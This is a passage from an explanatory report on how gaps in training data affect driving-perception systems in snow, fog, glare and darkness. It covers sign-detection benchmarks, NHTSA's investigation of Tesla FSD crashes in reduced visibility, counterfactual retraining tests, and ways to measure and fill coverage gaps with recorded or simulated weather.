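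The study has another limit that matters more for assigning fault. Mahin and colleagues did not train any detector on adverse images. YOLO11m scored 0.36 lower at night than in clear weather, but the experiment does not show how much of that loss night-time training images would have prevented. If a version trained on such images scored 0.35 at night, darkness itself would explain nearly all of the loss, whereas a score of 0.60 would mean that the training data caused most of it. Mahin and colleagues also do not state whether their detectors started from pretrained weights. If they did, some may already have been trained on images of snow and darkness.

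### Traffic signs in simulated weather

The nearest equivalent for traffic signs is *CURE-TSR* (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), which tested classifiers on cropped images of 14 types of sign, including the stop sign. The researchers used the film-effects program Adobe After Effects to add 12 kinds of impairment to road videos from Belgium, including rain, snow, haze, darkness, blur and a dirty lens, at five levels each. They trained seven simple classifiers on 7,292 unimpaired signs and tested them on 200,040 impaired ones.

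Severe blur and overexposure each lowered every classifier's accuracy by at least 27%. Darkening lowered it by a few per cent at most, although no training image had been darkened, because the software evened out each image's brightness and contrast before classifying it. Mahin and colleagues found large losses at night, but the two results are compatible. Darkening a daytime picture leaves its detail largely intact, whereas a real night adds headlight glare, camera noise and deep shadow.

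Temel, Kwon and colleagues also tried adding 3,080 impaired images to the training set, and average accuracy fell by 0.45%. They point out that these were impaired copies of signs already in the set, only 20 of each type, so the images added new conditions but no new signs. Pictures of different signs from a driving simulator raised accuracy by 0.2% to 2.9%, depending on the classifier. The classifiers were basic even for 2017, and the results are mainly of historical interest.

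A companion benchmark, CURE-TSD, tests detection in whole road scenes. Temel, Alshawi and colleagues (2019) describe its 5,733 videos in *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection*. The videos come from 49 stretches of Belgian video and 49 simulated drives. They set the severity levels by eye. Level 1 does not affect how well a person can see the signs, and level 5 makes small or distant signs nearly impossible to see. The snow effect covers the whole picture with a white glow and falling flakes, so the snow does not stick to a sign as the car approaches.

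The benchmark was used for a 2017 competition. The four best entries had a precision of 0.41 to 0.55 and a recall of 0.25 to 0.32 over the whole test set. Severe conditions lowered precision by 0.17 and recall by 0.28 on average. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (Temel, Chen and AlRegib, 2019) averaged the results of the two best algorithms on the Belgian videos alone. Precision fell from 0.50 to 0.36 (a 29% loss) and recall from 0.18 to 0.06 (a 68% loss). The paper's chart for level 5 alone shows losses of 20% in precision and 65% in recall.

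These numbers do not show what happens to a system trained in clear weather, because the competitors' training videos included every impairment at every level. The winning team used a separate network for each condition to locate the signs. Recall still fell sharply. Some of the drop was inevitable, since small signs are barely visible to anyone at level 5. The algorithms also performed poorly without impairments, finding fewer than one in five signs in the unimpaired Belgian videos.

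One of the two algorithms found 29% of the signs in the unimpaired videos and almost none after the researchers removed the colour. The other found about 7% in both cases. Temel and colleagues conclude that the better algorithm relied heavily on colour, much as the two-cue classifier does. That may be right, but the algorithm also found almost no signs in simulated rain or haze. Its software identified the condition in each video and processed the video accordingly, so a fault in that step could also have caused the failure on videos without colour.

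### Retraining one network on impaired images

In *DFR-TSD*, Ahmed, Kamal and Hasan (2020) used CURE-TSD to compare networks trained with and without impaired images. They tested only rain, snow, haze, dirty lenses and lens blur. SegU-Net, a network trained only on unimpaired videos, lost more recall as conditions worsened than any other system they tested, which they blame on its training data. Its overall recall was 35%, compared with 46% for Faster R-CNN and 44% for a similar detector called R-FCN, both trained on impaired and unimpaired videos.

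The comparison is inconclusive because the networks also differed in design. SegU-Net marks the pixels that belong to a sign, while the other two propose and classify boxes. Both of the box-based networks also started from weights pretrained on a large collection of everyday photographs.

The same experiments give a different impression when the design is kept fixed. SegU-Net found 80% of signs in unimpaired videos and 35% over the whole test. When Ahmed and colleagues retrained it on impaired videos as well, its overall recall rose to 39%, recovering only about a tenth of the loss, and its precision fell from 84% to 81%.

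Ahmed and colleagues then went back to the original SegU-Net, with its clear-weather weights, and placed a second network in front of it to clean up each image. They trained a version of this second network for each condition, using impaired frames and clean versions of the same frames. Recall rose to 71%. The impaired images therefore still contained enough information to find most of the signs. Impaired training images were very useful for recovering those signs, but ordinary retraining of SegU-Net had failed to make good use of them.

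The 71% result probably overstates what the method would achieve on a real road. The same software produced the rain in the training and test videos, and nobody can photograph a real scene with and without snow at the same moment. Even in the simulation, the full system found only 45% of signs in the heaviest snow, where Ahmed and colleagues observe that the signs had lost almost all their shape and colour.

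A poor result after retraining would therefore not prove that the stop-sign company's original data was adequate, because a better design might have made use of the same winter images.

### Fewer missed signs in heavy snow

In the newest large test on traffic signs, reported in August 2026, Lazar and colleagues found that their system missed 0.52% of signs in clear weather, 0.27% in heavy snow and 0.44% in heavy rain, but 0.72% in fog. It missed 0.17% at night and 0.67% by day. The lower rates in snow and rain do not necessarily mean that bad weather helps. The test covered 221,068 driving sequences, of which 2,046 were in heavy snow.

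Lazar and colleagues chose training sequences to cover all weather conditions, so theirs was not a clear-weather model. The system also combines a camera with lidar, and traffic signs stand out unusually well in lidar data because their coating reflects light back to its source. Its output also serves as labels for training other systems, which does not require it to run in real time. A camera-only recogniser trained on clear days has none of these advantages.

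Lazar and colleagues attribute the low figure in snow to slower driving. A slower car records more frames of each sign, and the system counts a sign as found if it detects it at any point as the car approaches. On a deliberately difficult set of recordings, the detector found only 73% of signs when each frame was scored separately, so having several frames of each sign clearly matters. A detector with a 50% chance of finding a sign in each frame, independently of the others, would miss about 3% of signs with five frames of each and 0.1% with ten.

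Driving slowly would help a detector much less when snow is stuck to a stop sign than when snow is falling. The snow-covered sign looks nearly the same in every frame, so a detector that fails on one frame will probably fail on the next. Falling flakes move and may leave the sign clear for an instant.

There are other possible reasons for the difference. The system missed 1.16% of signs on motorways and 0.32% in towns, so the miss rate in snow would be lower if the snow recordings included a larger share of town driving. Lazar and colleagues do not break down the weather figures by type of road. They warn that people find it harder to verify distant signs in the dark, and that the true miss rate at night may be higher than 0.17%. The same could be true in heavy snow, because a miss goes unrecorded if neither the system nor the human checker sees the sign.

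None of these weather experiments compares a large pretrained vision model with an ordinary one, so they don't show how much pretraining would reduce the performance loss. The closest evidence concerns partly hidden signs. Lazar and colleagues used DINOv2, a model trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, to estimate how much of each sign was hidden. When they left the pretrained model unchanged and trained only a final classifier on top, it recognised 13% of the signs that were three-quarters covered. Light further training on sign images raised this to 36%. A standard transformer trained from scratch reached 28%.

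Judging how much of a sign is hidden is a different task from finding it, and the obstructions were mostly objects such as vehicles and street furniture. But partial cover is one of the main effects of snow on a sign, and in this experiment general pretraining was not enough without examples from the task. The company could reasonably expect a pretrained model to help, provided it also trained the model on covered signs.

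### Production cars in simulated rain

A car's software may combine several sensors and many frames before the car brakes, so scores on photographs do not show what the car will do. The American motoring organisation AAA tested four cars on a track for *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), a study of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS). According to Jalopnik's *No, Your Driver Aids Won't Work In Storms*, the cars were a Buick Enclave, a Hyundai Santa Fe, a Toyota RAV4 and a Volkswagen Tiguan, all from the 2020 model year.

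AAA switched on the cars' automatic emergency braking and drove them towards a stationary vehicle. In simulated rain, they hit it in 17% of runs at 25 mph (40 km/h) and 33% of runs at 35 mph (56 km/h). In a separate lane-keeping test, the car crossed the lane marking in 69% of rainy runs. A dirty windscreen made little difference and caused no collisions at either speed.

The road stayed dry throughout, as Jalopnik notes, so the brakes had their normal grip. On a wet road, the cars would have needed longer to stop, and the lane markings might have been harder to see. The cars could therefore perform worse in real storms than in these tests. However, the cars are now six years old, and four models are a small sample. Test programmes have also begun to vary their conditions more. For 2026, the European safety assessor Euro NCAP added robustness layers, controlled changes to its standard scenarios.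 Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, measure how these changes affect a car's sensors.

AAA's track tests provide the most realistic evidence here about consequences. They are the least informative about causes because AAA tested finished cars and did not examine the images used to train their networks. A car whose network was trained on thousands of hours of rain could still have collided because water on the windscreen blurred the camera's view or because the software waited too long for confirmation before braking.

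## Telling missing training data apart from other causes of a failure

When a car fitted with the company's recogniser drives through a snowy junction without stopping, a witness cannot tell why. The recogniser may never have learned what a stop sign looks like in snow. But the car would also fail to stop if slush covered the lens, or if the recogniser detected the sign and another part of the software failed to brake. Training on winter images could improve the recogniser, but it would not help if the lens was covered.

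### Five possible causes

The table gives five causes of the same missed stop and what an investigator would find in the car's records for each.

| Cause | What happens at the junction | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | The camera captures the sign, but the recogniser never learned to find it in snow | A usable image with no box around the sign |
| Sensor did not capture the information | Slush on the lens blocks the view of the sign | An image with no trace of the sign |
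| Failure to notice degraded sight | The software does not register that the camera's view is poor, so the car neither slows nor warns the driver | A poor image, with a late alert or none |
| Planning error | The recogniser finds the sign, but the car does not brake for it | A box around the sign and no braking command |
| Driver did not act | The driver has time to see the sign or respond to an alert, but does not brake | A visible sign or a timely alert, and no use of the brake pedal |

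Some cars have separate software that detects when the sensors' view is degraded. If that software is a trained network, its training data can also have gaps. A company might collect thousands of images of vehicles in fog for its object detector but too few images labelled "visibility too poor" for the network that should trigger a warning. Missing training data could then explain why the car gave no warning, even if the object detector's training set was good.

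Planning software decides how the car should move, given what the perception system reports. It can make a mistake even when the detection is correct, for example by wrongly treating a stop sign as applying to a side road. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating traffic violations by Tesla cars and has to separate perception errors from planning errors. In a 2025 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, NHTSA says it will assess whether the software detects signals, signs and lane markings accurately and whether it responds to them appropriately.

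Occasionally the records clearly indicate that the driver caused the crash. Federal investigators found that a Tesla driver in Texas had pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding Autopilot, in a crash into a house that killed a 76-year-old woman, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Better perception would probably have made no difference.

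### The counterfactual test

The most direct test for a coverage gap is to add images of the missing condition to the training set and retrain the recogniser, keeping the camera, the network's design and the training procedure the same. If the retrained version finds the sign in the images recorded before the failure, early enough for the car to stop, the gap was a cause.

The added images should be ones the company could have collected beforehand, showing other signs at other junctions. Training on the failure images would prove little, because the network could memorise them.

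The tester also needs a comparison, since any retraining changes the weights and a new network might detect the sign by luck. The tester could train ten networks with added snowy images and ten with the same number of added clear images, each from different starting weights. If nine of the ten clear-weather networks miss the sign and only two of the ten trained with snow do, the snowy images prevented roughly seven of every nine misses, and the lack of them is very probably a cause of the failure. If only four of the clear-weather networks miss the sign and the snow-trained networks still miss it twice, the snowy images prevented about half of the misses, and the company's recogniser may have failed partly through bad luck in training.

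If retraining brings little improvement, the result is harder to interpret, because another design might have learned from the same images. For example, the sign detector that Ahmed and colleagues tested improved little with retraining but a great deal when a second network cleaned up its images.

### Two weaker tests

Retraining the recogniser requires the original training set and software, which outsiders rarely have. An investigator who has only the recorded image can ask a person to read the sign from it. If the person succeeds, the camera captured enough information, which rules out a sensor failure for that frame. The result doesn't show that the recogniser would have learned to use that information.

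Viewers should not be told whether the image contains a stop sign, because a person who knows there was one is likely to see it in a grey smudge. A fair test mixes the image with similar ones that contain no stop sign. It also uses the frame that the software received, because a witness's memory or a phone video could be much clearer or much worse than the car's own image.

The other test is to retrain on the failure images and see whether this fixes the case without breaking others. It is weaker than the counterfactual test because the network may have memorised the answers for those images. Retraining can also fix one failure while causing many false alarms, for example if the network learns to report every snow-covered lump on a post as a stop sign. Engineers should therefore measure recall on other snowy stop signs, count false alarms in snowy scenes without stop signs, and repeat the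 clear-weather test in case the retrained network has become worse at its original task.

### Four failures put to the tests

Suppose wet snow covers the lower half of a stop sign, leaving the upper edges of the octagon and some red visible, and the recogniser misses the sign. A person can identify it from the image, so the camera captured enough detail. Training on other half-covered signs would probably have taught the recogniser to find this one. If so, a gap in the training data caused the failure. To confirm this, the company would have to retrain the recogniser on such signs and test it again.

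If snow hides the whole sign, including its outline, neither a person nor a retrained recogniser can tell it from any other snow-covered sign. A sharper camera would not help, because the light reaching it would come from the snow, and a lidar would measure the shape of the snow. A map that recorded the stop sign would have prevented the failure, so the cause is the system's reliance on seeing the sign. But if the outline is visible, missing training data is again a plausible cause.

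Glare can erase a sign from an image because a camera can only record brightness up to a maximum, which is 255 in a standard digital image. If the sign would measure 400 and the sky behind it 900, the camera records both as 255, and no amount of training can restore the difference between them. With a quarter of the exposure time, the values would have been 100 and 225, and the sign would have stood out. Fixing this failure requires a different exposure or a different camera.

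Weaker glare spreads a pale haze over the picture without pushing pixels to their maximum value. If it adds 100 to every pixel, a sign at 100 against a background at 60 becomes 200 against 160. The difference of 40 remains, and a network trained on hazy images could learn to use it. An investigator who knows the sun was shining into the camera therefore still has to check the pixel values before ruling out a coverage gap.

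The test that relies on a human viewer can give the wrong answer when the road is dark. Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothing averages 14 on the same scale and the road behind averages 10, while random camera noise shifts each pixel by about 8. On an ordinary screen, the viewer may see only black. But if the pedestrian covers 400 pixels and the noise in each is independent, averaging the pixels reduces the noise to 8/√400, or 0.4. The difference of 4 between pedestrian and road is then ten times the noise, and a network trained on night images could detect it. The investigator should brighten the image before showing it to anyone, and should trust the retraining result over the viewer's opinion if the two disagree.

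At five times the distance, the same pedestrian covers only 16 pixels. The noise in the average is then 2, and a difference of 4 is much harder to tell from chance. The pedestrian becomes easier to distinguish as the car approaches, so the test has to check whether the network detects the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. A car at 60 km/h needs about 28 metres to stop on a dry road, assuming a half-second delay and firm braking. If a retrained network detects the pedestrian only at 15 metres, the missing night images did not cause the collision, although they might have made it more severe by delaying braking.

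### Several causes at once

A crash can have more than one of these causes. Suppose the company's recogniser misses 70% of stop signs in snow, the system that should warn of degraded vision fails to respond in half of those cases, and the driver then fails to stop in 10% of those. The car runs 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 3.5%, of the stop signs it meets in snow. A perfect recogniser, a perfect warning system or a perfectly attentive driver would each have prevented all of these failures, so there is no sensible way to divide the cause among the three by percentage. A court may divide responsibility between a manufacturer and a driver, but it needs more than these figures to do so.

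The multiplication is also valid only if the three failures are independent, which is unlikely. Snow that hides a sign from the camera partly hides it from the driver too. A driver who has watched the system stop correctly all summer may also pay less attention in December. The true figure could therefore be well above 3.5%.

Changing one thing at a time can make a real cause look irrelevant. Suppose strong glare saturates the camera and the training set contains no images with glare. Adding such images would not help, because the camera recorded nothing useful. A better camera alone might not help either, because it would produce hazy pictures unlike any in the training set. Both changes together would have prevented the failure, so an investigator who suspects two faults in a row should test the remedies together as well as separately.

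### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in reduced visibility

Any of the five causes could explain the crashes in NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software. Despite its name, FSD requires drivers to pay attention and intervene if needed, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in which cars using FSD had entered areas of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian.

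By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine incidents, including one death, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary stage of the investigation. A second document with the same title and date opened an engineering analysis (EA26002) of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and lists six more recent incidents that may be related.

FSD relies on cameras alone. Tesla began moving away from combining cameras with radar in mid-2021, and developed a "degradation detection system" to detect when the cameras' visibility was poor. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this system either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

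NHTSA does not name training data as the cause in either March 2026 document. It defines the alleged defect as a failure to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver appropriately. The undetected vehicles are consistent with a gap in the training data, because a network trained on few vehicles in glare or dust might well miss one. They are equally consistent with a camera that recorded no usable trace of the vehicle. Either explanation could also account for the cases in which FSD tracked a vehicle and then lost it, even though the network had evidently recognised that vehicle in an earlier image.

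Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had been running it. This is modest evidence that a failure to detect degraded visibility contributed to those three, though "affected" could mean only that the driver would have received an earlier alert and still ignored it. Tesla's analysis does not identify what caused the other six.

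Tesla also told NHTSA about "data and labeling limitations" in its crash records. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026) explains that Tesla cited these limitations when it was trying to identify similar incidents, so the phrase is not an admission about training images. NHTSA believes the limitations may have led to under-reporting, so the count of nine could be too low.

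Tesla removed radar from its cars, so they may have had the wrong sensors. Radar cannot read a sign, but it can measure the distance to a vehicle through fog or dust that blocks a camera's view. NHTSA has asked Tesla for all material related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) predicts that the document contains Tesla's analysis in favour of radar, but this is a guess based on the document's title. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told Electrek's editor that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. He added that no such radar was available when Tesla decided to remove radar, and that cameras alone were safer than cameras with ordinary radar.

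Image processing may also explain failures in glare. Tesla said in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting", which it claimed eliminates the performance loss from glare. The term suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. If the claim is right, some of the cameras may have captured vehicles that earlier software erased while preparing the image, and training on more of the processed images would not have recovered them.

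The drivers' role is also uncertain. In a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA says that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. The agency asks Tesla why it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and whether its public statement that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" is accurate. A driver who believed that statement would have had less reason to take over in fog.

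### Evidence that would identify the cause

An investigation starts with the recorded images. For each crash, NHTSA asked Tesla for the car's data logs, the path that FSD planned to take, and video with and without the software's annotations. Perception is at fault if the plain video shows a vehicle that the annotated video does not mark, and planning is at fault if FSD marked the vehicle but still planned a path through it. NHTSA also asked for the time between the last visibility alert and the crash, which would help to show whether the driver had enough time to act. The sensor's original readings would be better evidence than ordinary video, because compression can remove the faint detail that distinguishes a gap in the training data from a sensor failure.

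These recordings do not always survive. Senator Markey's office warns in a June 2026 letter that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends a car's data to Tesla, and the company's automated reporting system then receives nothing.

Training records come next, broken down by condition. NHTSA asked Tesla how many training, validation and test examples showed fog, glare or airborne dust, and when it had expanded or changed the datasets. It also requested ten random examples of each condition. This request covers "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", which are part of the system that detects degraded visibility. The answers could reveal a coverage gap in that system, but not in the network that detects vehicles, for which NHTSA did not request the same counts. To check that network, an investigator would need to know how many vehicles appear in fog, glare and dust in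 the dataset used to train the software version that each car was running when it crashed.

NHTSA asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. If the distance fell from, for example, 150 metres in clear air to 40 metres in fog, that would establish that fog matters, but either the camera or the training data could be responsible. The agency also asked what Tesla had changed to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and what trade-offs followed. If Tesla had raised a confidence threshold for this purpose, FSD might have ignored a vehicle that its network had detected with low confidence, which would be another possible explanation for a failure.

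Retraining experiments would provide the strongest evidence about training data, and in practice only Tesla could run them. Its engineers would take the software version from each crash, retrain it with and without extra images of the condition involved, and run both versions on the crash recording. The comparison would be valid only until one version would have braked, because braking would have changed every later image. NHTSA asked Tesla to assess whether photon counting would have improved detection in each crash, which is the same kind of test applied to image processing, but it did not ask for retraining experiments.

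Tesla's answers on the Failsafe training data were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer eight other requests, including those for the crash recordings and the "Radar Saves Us" material. As of early December, NHTSA does not appear to have published any of the answers, closed the analysis or sought a recall.

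Much of the evidence may never become public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire earlier response, so there is no public version. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) asks for similar protection for material the company had marked as confidential in a submission about eight reported incidents. Even if NHTSA identifies the cause of these crashes, outsiders may therefore be unable to check its reasoning.

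## Choosing and testing training data for the conditions of use

Finding out after a crash whether gaps in the training images caused it is slow and sometimes impossible. Looking for gaps before the product goes on sale is easier, because the company still has its images, its training software and time to collect more images, for example by driving in snow. The company has to list the conditions its recogniser will be used in and count how many training images it has for each.

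### Coverage, size and natural frequency

Once a company has listed the conditions in its operational design domain, it can count the independent training examples of each. Thirty frames of one sign from one drive count as one example. The training set covers a condition if it contains at least a minimum number of independent examples of it, and its coverage is the share of listed conditions that it covers. The company has to find the minimum by experiment, adding examples of a condition until the score on new images of that condition stops improving much.

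The size of the dataset is the sum of all the n(c), so it can grow without any increase in coverage.

A dataset can also be representative, meaning that each condition's share of the data matches its share of driving, and still have poor coverage. Suppose the company records all year and picks 100,000 frames at random. If 3% of frames show snow, 2% of those contain a stop sign, and a tenth of those signs have snow stuck to them, the dataset contains six snow-covered stop signs (100,000 × 0.03 × 0.02 × 0.1). The sample is representative, but six examples are too few to learn from. If 2% of all frames contain a stop sign, the dataset has 2,000 stop signs, and a network that missed only the six snow-covered ones would still find 99.7% of them.

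The company should therefore include far more snow-covered signs than a random sample would contain, probably hundreds. A network trained on such a set may report stop signs in snowy scenes where there are none. Weighting each image by q(x)/p(x) can correct for this now that p(x) is no longer zero, but it also removes some of the added emphasis on snow.

The mix of conditions in a test set can also differ from the mix on the road. The company can test enough images of each condition to get a reliable score for it, then weight the scores by how often each condition occurs on its customers' roads.

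### Counting the combinations

Conditions occur together, so the number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose a developer is training a classifier on the 43 types of sign in the German benchmark and distinguishes five kinds of weather, four light levels and three distances. There are then 5 × 4 × 3 × 43, or 2,580, combinations. The benchmark has 39,209 training images, according to Berghoff and colleagues, or an average of 15 per combination. The real distribution is much less even, because all the images come from daytime video and every night combination is empty. In addition, 15 images of one sign type could all show the same physical sign as a car drove past it.

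Testing requires even more images. If the classifier's error rate in a cell is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 4.9%. A tester who sees no errors in 300 trials can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. Testing all 2,580 cells this way takes 774,000 images, about 20 times the size of the training set.

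Even an excellent classifier would probably not pass such a test without errors. With a true error rate of 0.1% everywhere, each cell has a 26% chance of at least one error in 300 trials, so about 670 cells would have errors. A single error raises the upper limit on a cell's error rate to about 1.6%, and the tester would need more images of that cell to lower it.

The stop-sign company has a much smaller problem, because its recogniser has only one class. Its grid has 60 cells, which need 18,000 test images. The three distances take no extra driving, since every approach to a sign provides a far, a middle and a near view. To test snow at all four light levels, the company needs 300 signs at each level, or 1,200 approaches. If a test car passes 20 different stop signs an hour, that takes 60 hours of driving in snow, which the company can do in one winter.

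A developer with a larger grid can save effort by testing every pair of values, such as snow with dusk or dusk with a distant sign, instead of every four-way combination. For the 2,580-cell grid, 215 well-chosen combinations include every pair, and testing them takes 64,500 images. This approach may miss failures that occur only when three or four conditions coincide. Berghoff and colleagues show that testing conditions one at a time is not enough. Shifting the sign within the image caused errors on 5.3% of images, and changing its size caused errors on 7.0%. Together these account for at most 12.3% of images, but 14.5% failed when both could change, so at least 2.2% failed only under the combination.

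### How an average hides a gap

Suppose a recogniser is right 99% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in bad weather. It scores 97.8% on a test set with 3% bad weather, but 87.3% in a region where 30% of driving is in bad weather.

The average can also lead engineers to work on the wrong improvement. On that test set, raising clear-weather accuracy from 99% to 99.5% adds 0.49 points to the overall score, while raising bad-weather accuracy from 60% to 75% adds 0.45. A team that compares versions by their overall score would choose the first improvement, although the second would prevent far more missed signs in the snowy region.

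The remedy is to report a score for each condition and require a minimum in each, which works only if the test set has enough images of each condition. If 3% of a 1,000-image test set shows bad weather, that is only 30 images. A system that classifies 18 of them correctly could plausibly have a true accuracy in bad weather anywhere from about 42% to 75%.

### Recording the missing conditions

The most direct way to fill a gap is to record the missing condition. Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, measured how much this helps at night. Xu trained a small detector, YOLOv5s, on five sets of 40,000 BDD100K images with different numbers of night images, then tested each version only on night images. The table gives the mAP50 of each version and the result of adding daytime images that software had converted to night.

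| Real night images out of 40,000 | Without converted images | With converted images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.318 | 0.379 |
| 5,000 | 0.419 | 0.443 |
| 10,000 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| 15,000 | 0.441 | 0.454 |
| 20,000 | 0.455 | 0.457 |

In Xu's experiment, the first 5,000 night images raised the score by 0.101, and the next 15,000 raised it by only 0.036. The total number of images stayed the same, so the improvement came from the conditions covered, not from more data. Mahin and colleagues trained only on clear days, so their experiment lacks this comparison. Xu's results show that a substantial part of the loss at night comes from the training data and that a modest number of night images can recover it. Xu used a single random seed, so differences of a few thousandths mean little. Xu also tested only at night, so any loss in daytime performance is unknown.

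*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) points out two practical limits on recording in fog: the weather is unpredictable, and foggy streets have fewer vehicles and pedestrians to photograph. The second limit hardly affects the company, because stop signs stay in place whatever the weather.

A developer with a large fleet may already have the images it needs but be unable to find them. The chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional said in January 2026 that less than 1% of the driving data its fleet collects is helpful, according to Tech Brew. Motional built a system called Omnitag to search its recordings automatically.

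### Simulated weather

Developers can also add weather to clear images with software. The original labels still apply because the sign has not moved. Fog is relatively easy to simulate, since an established optical rule, Koschmieder's law, describes its effect on each pixel:

I = J · t + A · (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

J is the pixel's brightness in clear air, I is its brightness in fog, A is the brightness of the fog itself, d is the distance to the object, and β is the density of the fog. A visibility of 100 metres corresponds to a β of about 0.03. Suppose the fog has a brightness of 200, and a sign with a brightness of 100 stands 50 metres away, just in front of a wall with a brightness of 60. In the simulated image, the sign's brightness is 178 and the wall's is 169, so the difference shrinks from 40 to 9. If the sign and wall were 20 metres away, the difference would be 22.

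Mohamed and Huang built a simulator on this law and used it to add fog to 270,000 images from the driverless-car company Waymo, with a neural network estimating the distance of each pixel. Detectors trained on 75% of the images with mixed fog densities did about as well as detectors trained on all the images with a single fog density.

The benefit in real fog was much smaller. Mohamed and Huang trained a detector first on simulated fog and then on real fog. With the default learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, the simulated images made the detector worse. With a rate ten times higher, the detector beat one trained on real fog alone by at most 0.0117 mAP. People had preferred these simulated images to those of an established method in 93% of 440 comparisons, so fog that looks convincing to a person is not necessarily good training data.

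Simulated weather has its own distribution, so a network trained on simulated snow learns cues that work there, including some that real snow lacks. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a study of drone detection, observes that software which overlays rain streaks on a photograph ignores the scene's shape and lighting, and often leaves obvious streaks and colour shifts. *RealWeather* (2026) finds that simulation-based methods reproduce common rain and snow patterns but often struggle with how weather interacts with a scene. The generator in that study produces raindrops on the windscreen, splashes, reflections from wet roads and settled snow more naturally than these methods do.

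A simulator that only adds falling flakes doesn't fill the most important gap in the company's training data, which is signs with snow stuck to them. The company could paste white patches over parts of the signs in its clear images, much like CutOut, a standard technique that blanks out part of each training image. The patches would look crude, but some would cover most of the red and leave the outline visible, so the network could no longer rely so heavily on colour.

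Simulation can be more useful when real images are very scarce. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a review by Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), describes a study that added many simulated images of military vehicles to a small set of real ones. Detection improved, and improved further when the simulated images were more varied. A car company can photograph its own country's roads every winter, so it needs simulated images less.

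The company should test on real weather, whatever data it trains on. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) took detectors trained on synthetic bad weather and tested them unchanged on recordings of real rain, sleet, fog and snow. Its method beat an earlier one by 2.7 to 3.6 points of average precision. This comparison does not show how much better either method would have been with real bad-weather training data.

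### Translating clear images into bad weather

A developer can also train a network to generate pictures of the missing condition. Xu used CycleGAN, which learns to turn daytime pictures into night pictures without needing paired pictures of the same scene. It has two generators, one for each direction, and two discriminators that learn to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. Each generator learns to make pictures that its discriminator classifies as real. Training also penalizes the generators when a picture converted to night and back does not match the original, which makes them less likely to move or delete objects. The boxes drawn on the daytime picture can then serve as labels for the night version.

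As the table shows, converted images raised the night score from 0.318 to 0.379 when the detector had no real night images to train on. This gain was about 60% of the gain from 5,000 real night images. When the training data included 20,000 real night images, adding converted images raised the score by 0.002, which could easily be chance. Some of the converted images contained artefacts, such as green noise in the sky.

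Even the first result required real night photographs, because Xu trained CycleGAN on 4,386 of them. The method saved the work of labelling these photographs, but someone still had to take them. It would save the stop-sign company little work, because the company would still have to drive through snow to collect images for the generator, which takes more effort than drawing a box around each stop sign.

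Shapiro and colleagues trained their converter using matching clear and bad-weather pairs from a simulator, so they didn't need real bad-weather images. They then trained a large pretrained model, which assigns a class to every pixel, on ACDC's clear images and converted versions showing fog, rain, snow and night. On real bad-weather images, the model scored 78.57% on mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. The converted images improved the score by only 1.85% in relative terms, perhaps because the pretrained model already handled bad weather fairly well.

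### Training against learned snow and rain

Converting each image once gives the network one version of the weather. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, instead search for the version that causes the network most difficulty. They first train a generator G on unlabelled images from both conditions. G(x, δ) is image x with weather added, and δ controls how that weather looks. They then look for the classifier f that minimises

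Σ p(x) · max_δ ℓ(f(G(x, δ)), y)

For each training image, the algorithm searches for the δ with the highest loss and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. One version tries several random values of δ and keeps the one with the highest loss. A second changes δ step by step to increase the loss, and a third skips the search and trains on random values.

The method is promising for conditions that are hard to record at their most severe. Robey and colleagues trained the generator on unlabelled CURE-TSR images of traffic signs with no snow and with mild simulated snow (level 2 of 5), and trained the classifier on labelled images of clear signs. In the heaviest snow, the classifier was 70.7% accurate, compared with 60.9% for one trained in the ordinary way on labelled images of both clear and mildly snowy signs. The gain was larger in the heaviest haze (70.1% against 47.5%) and smaller in the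 heaviest rain (74.8% against 66.9%).

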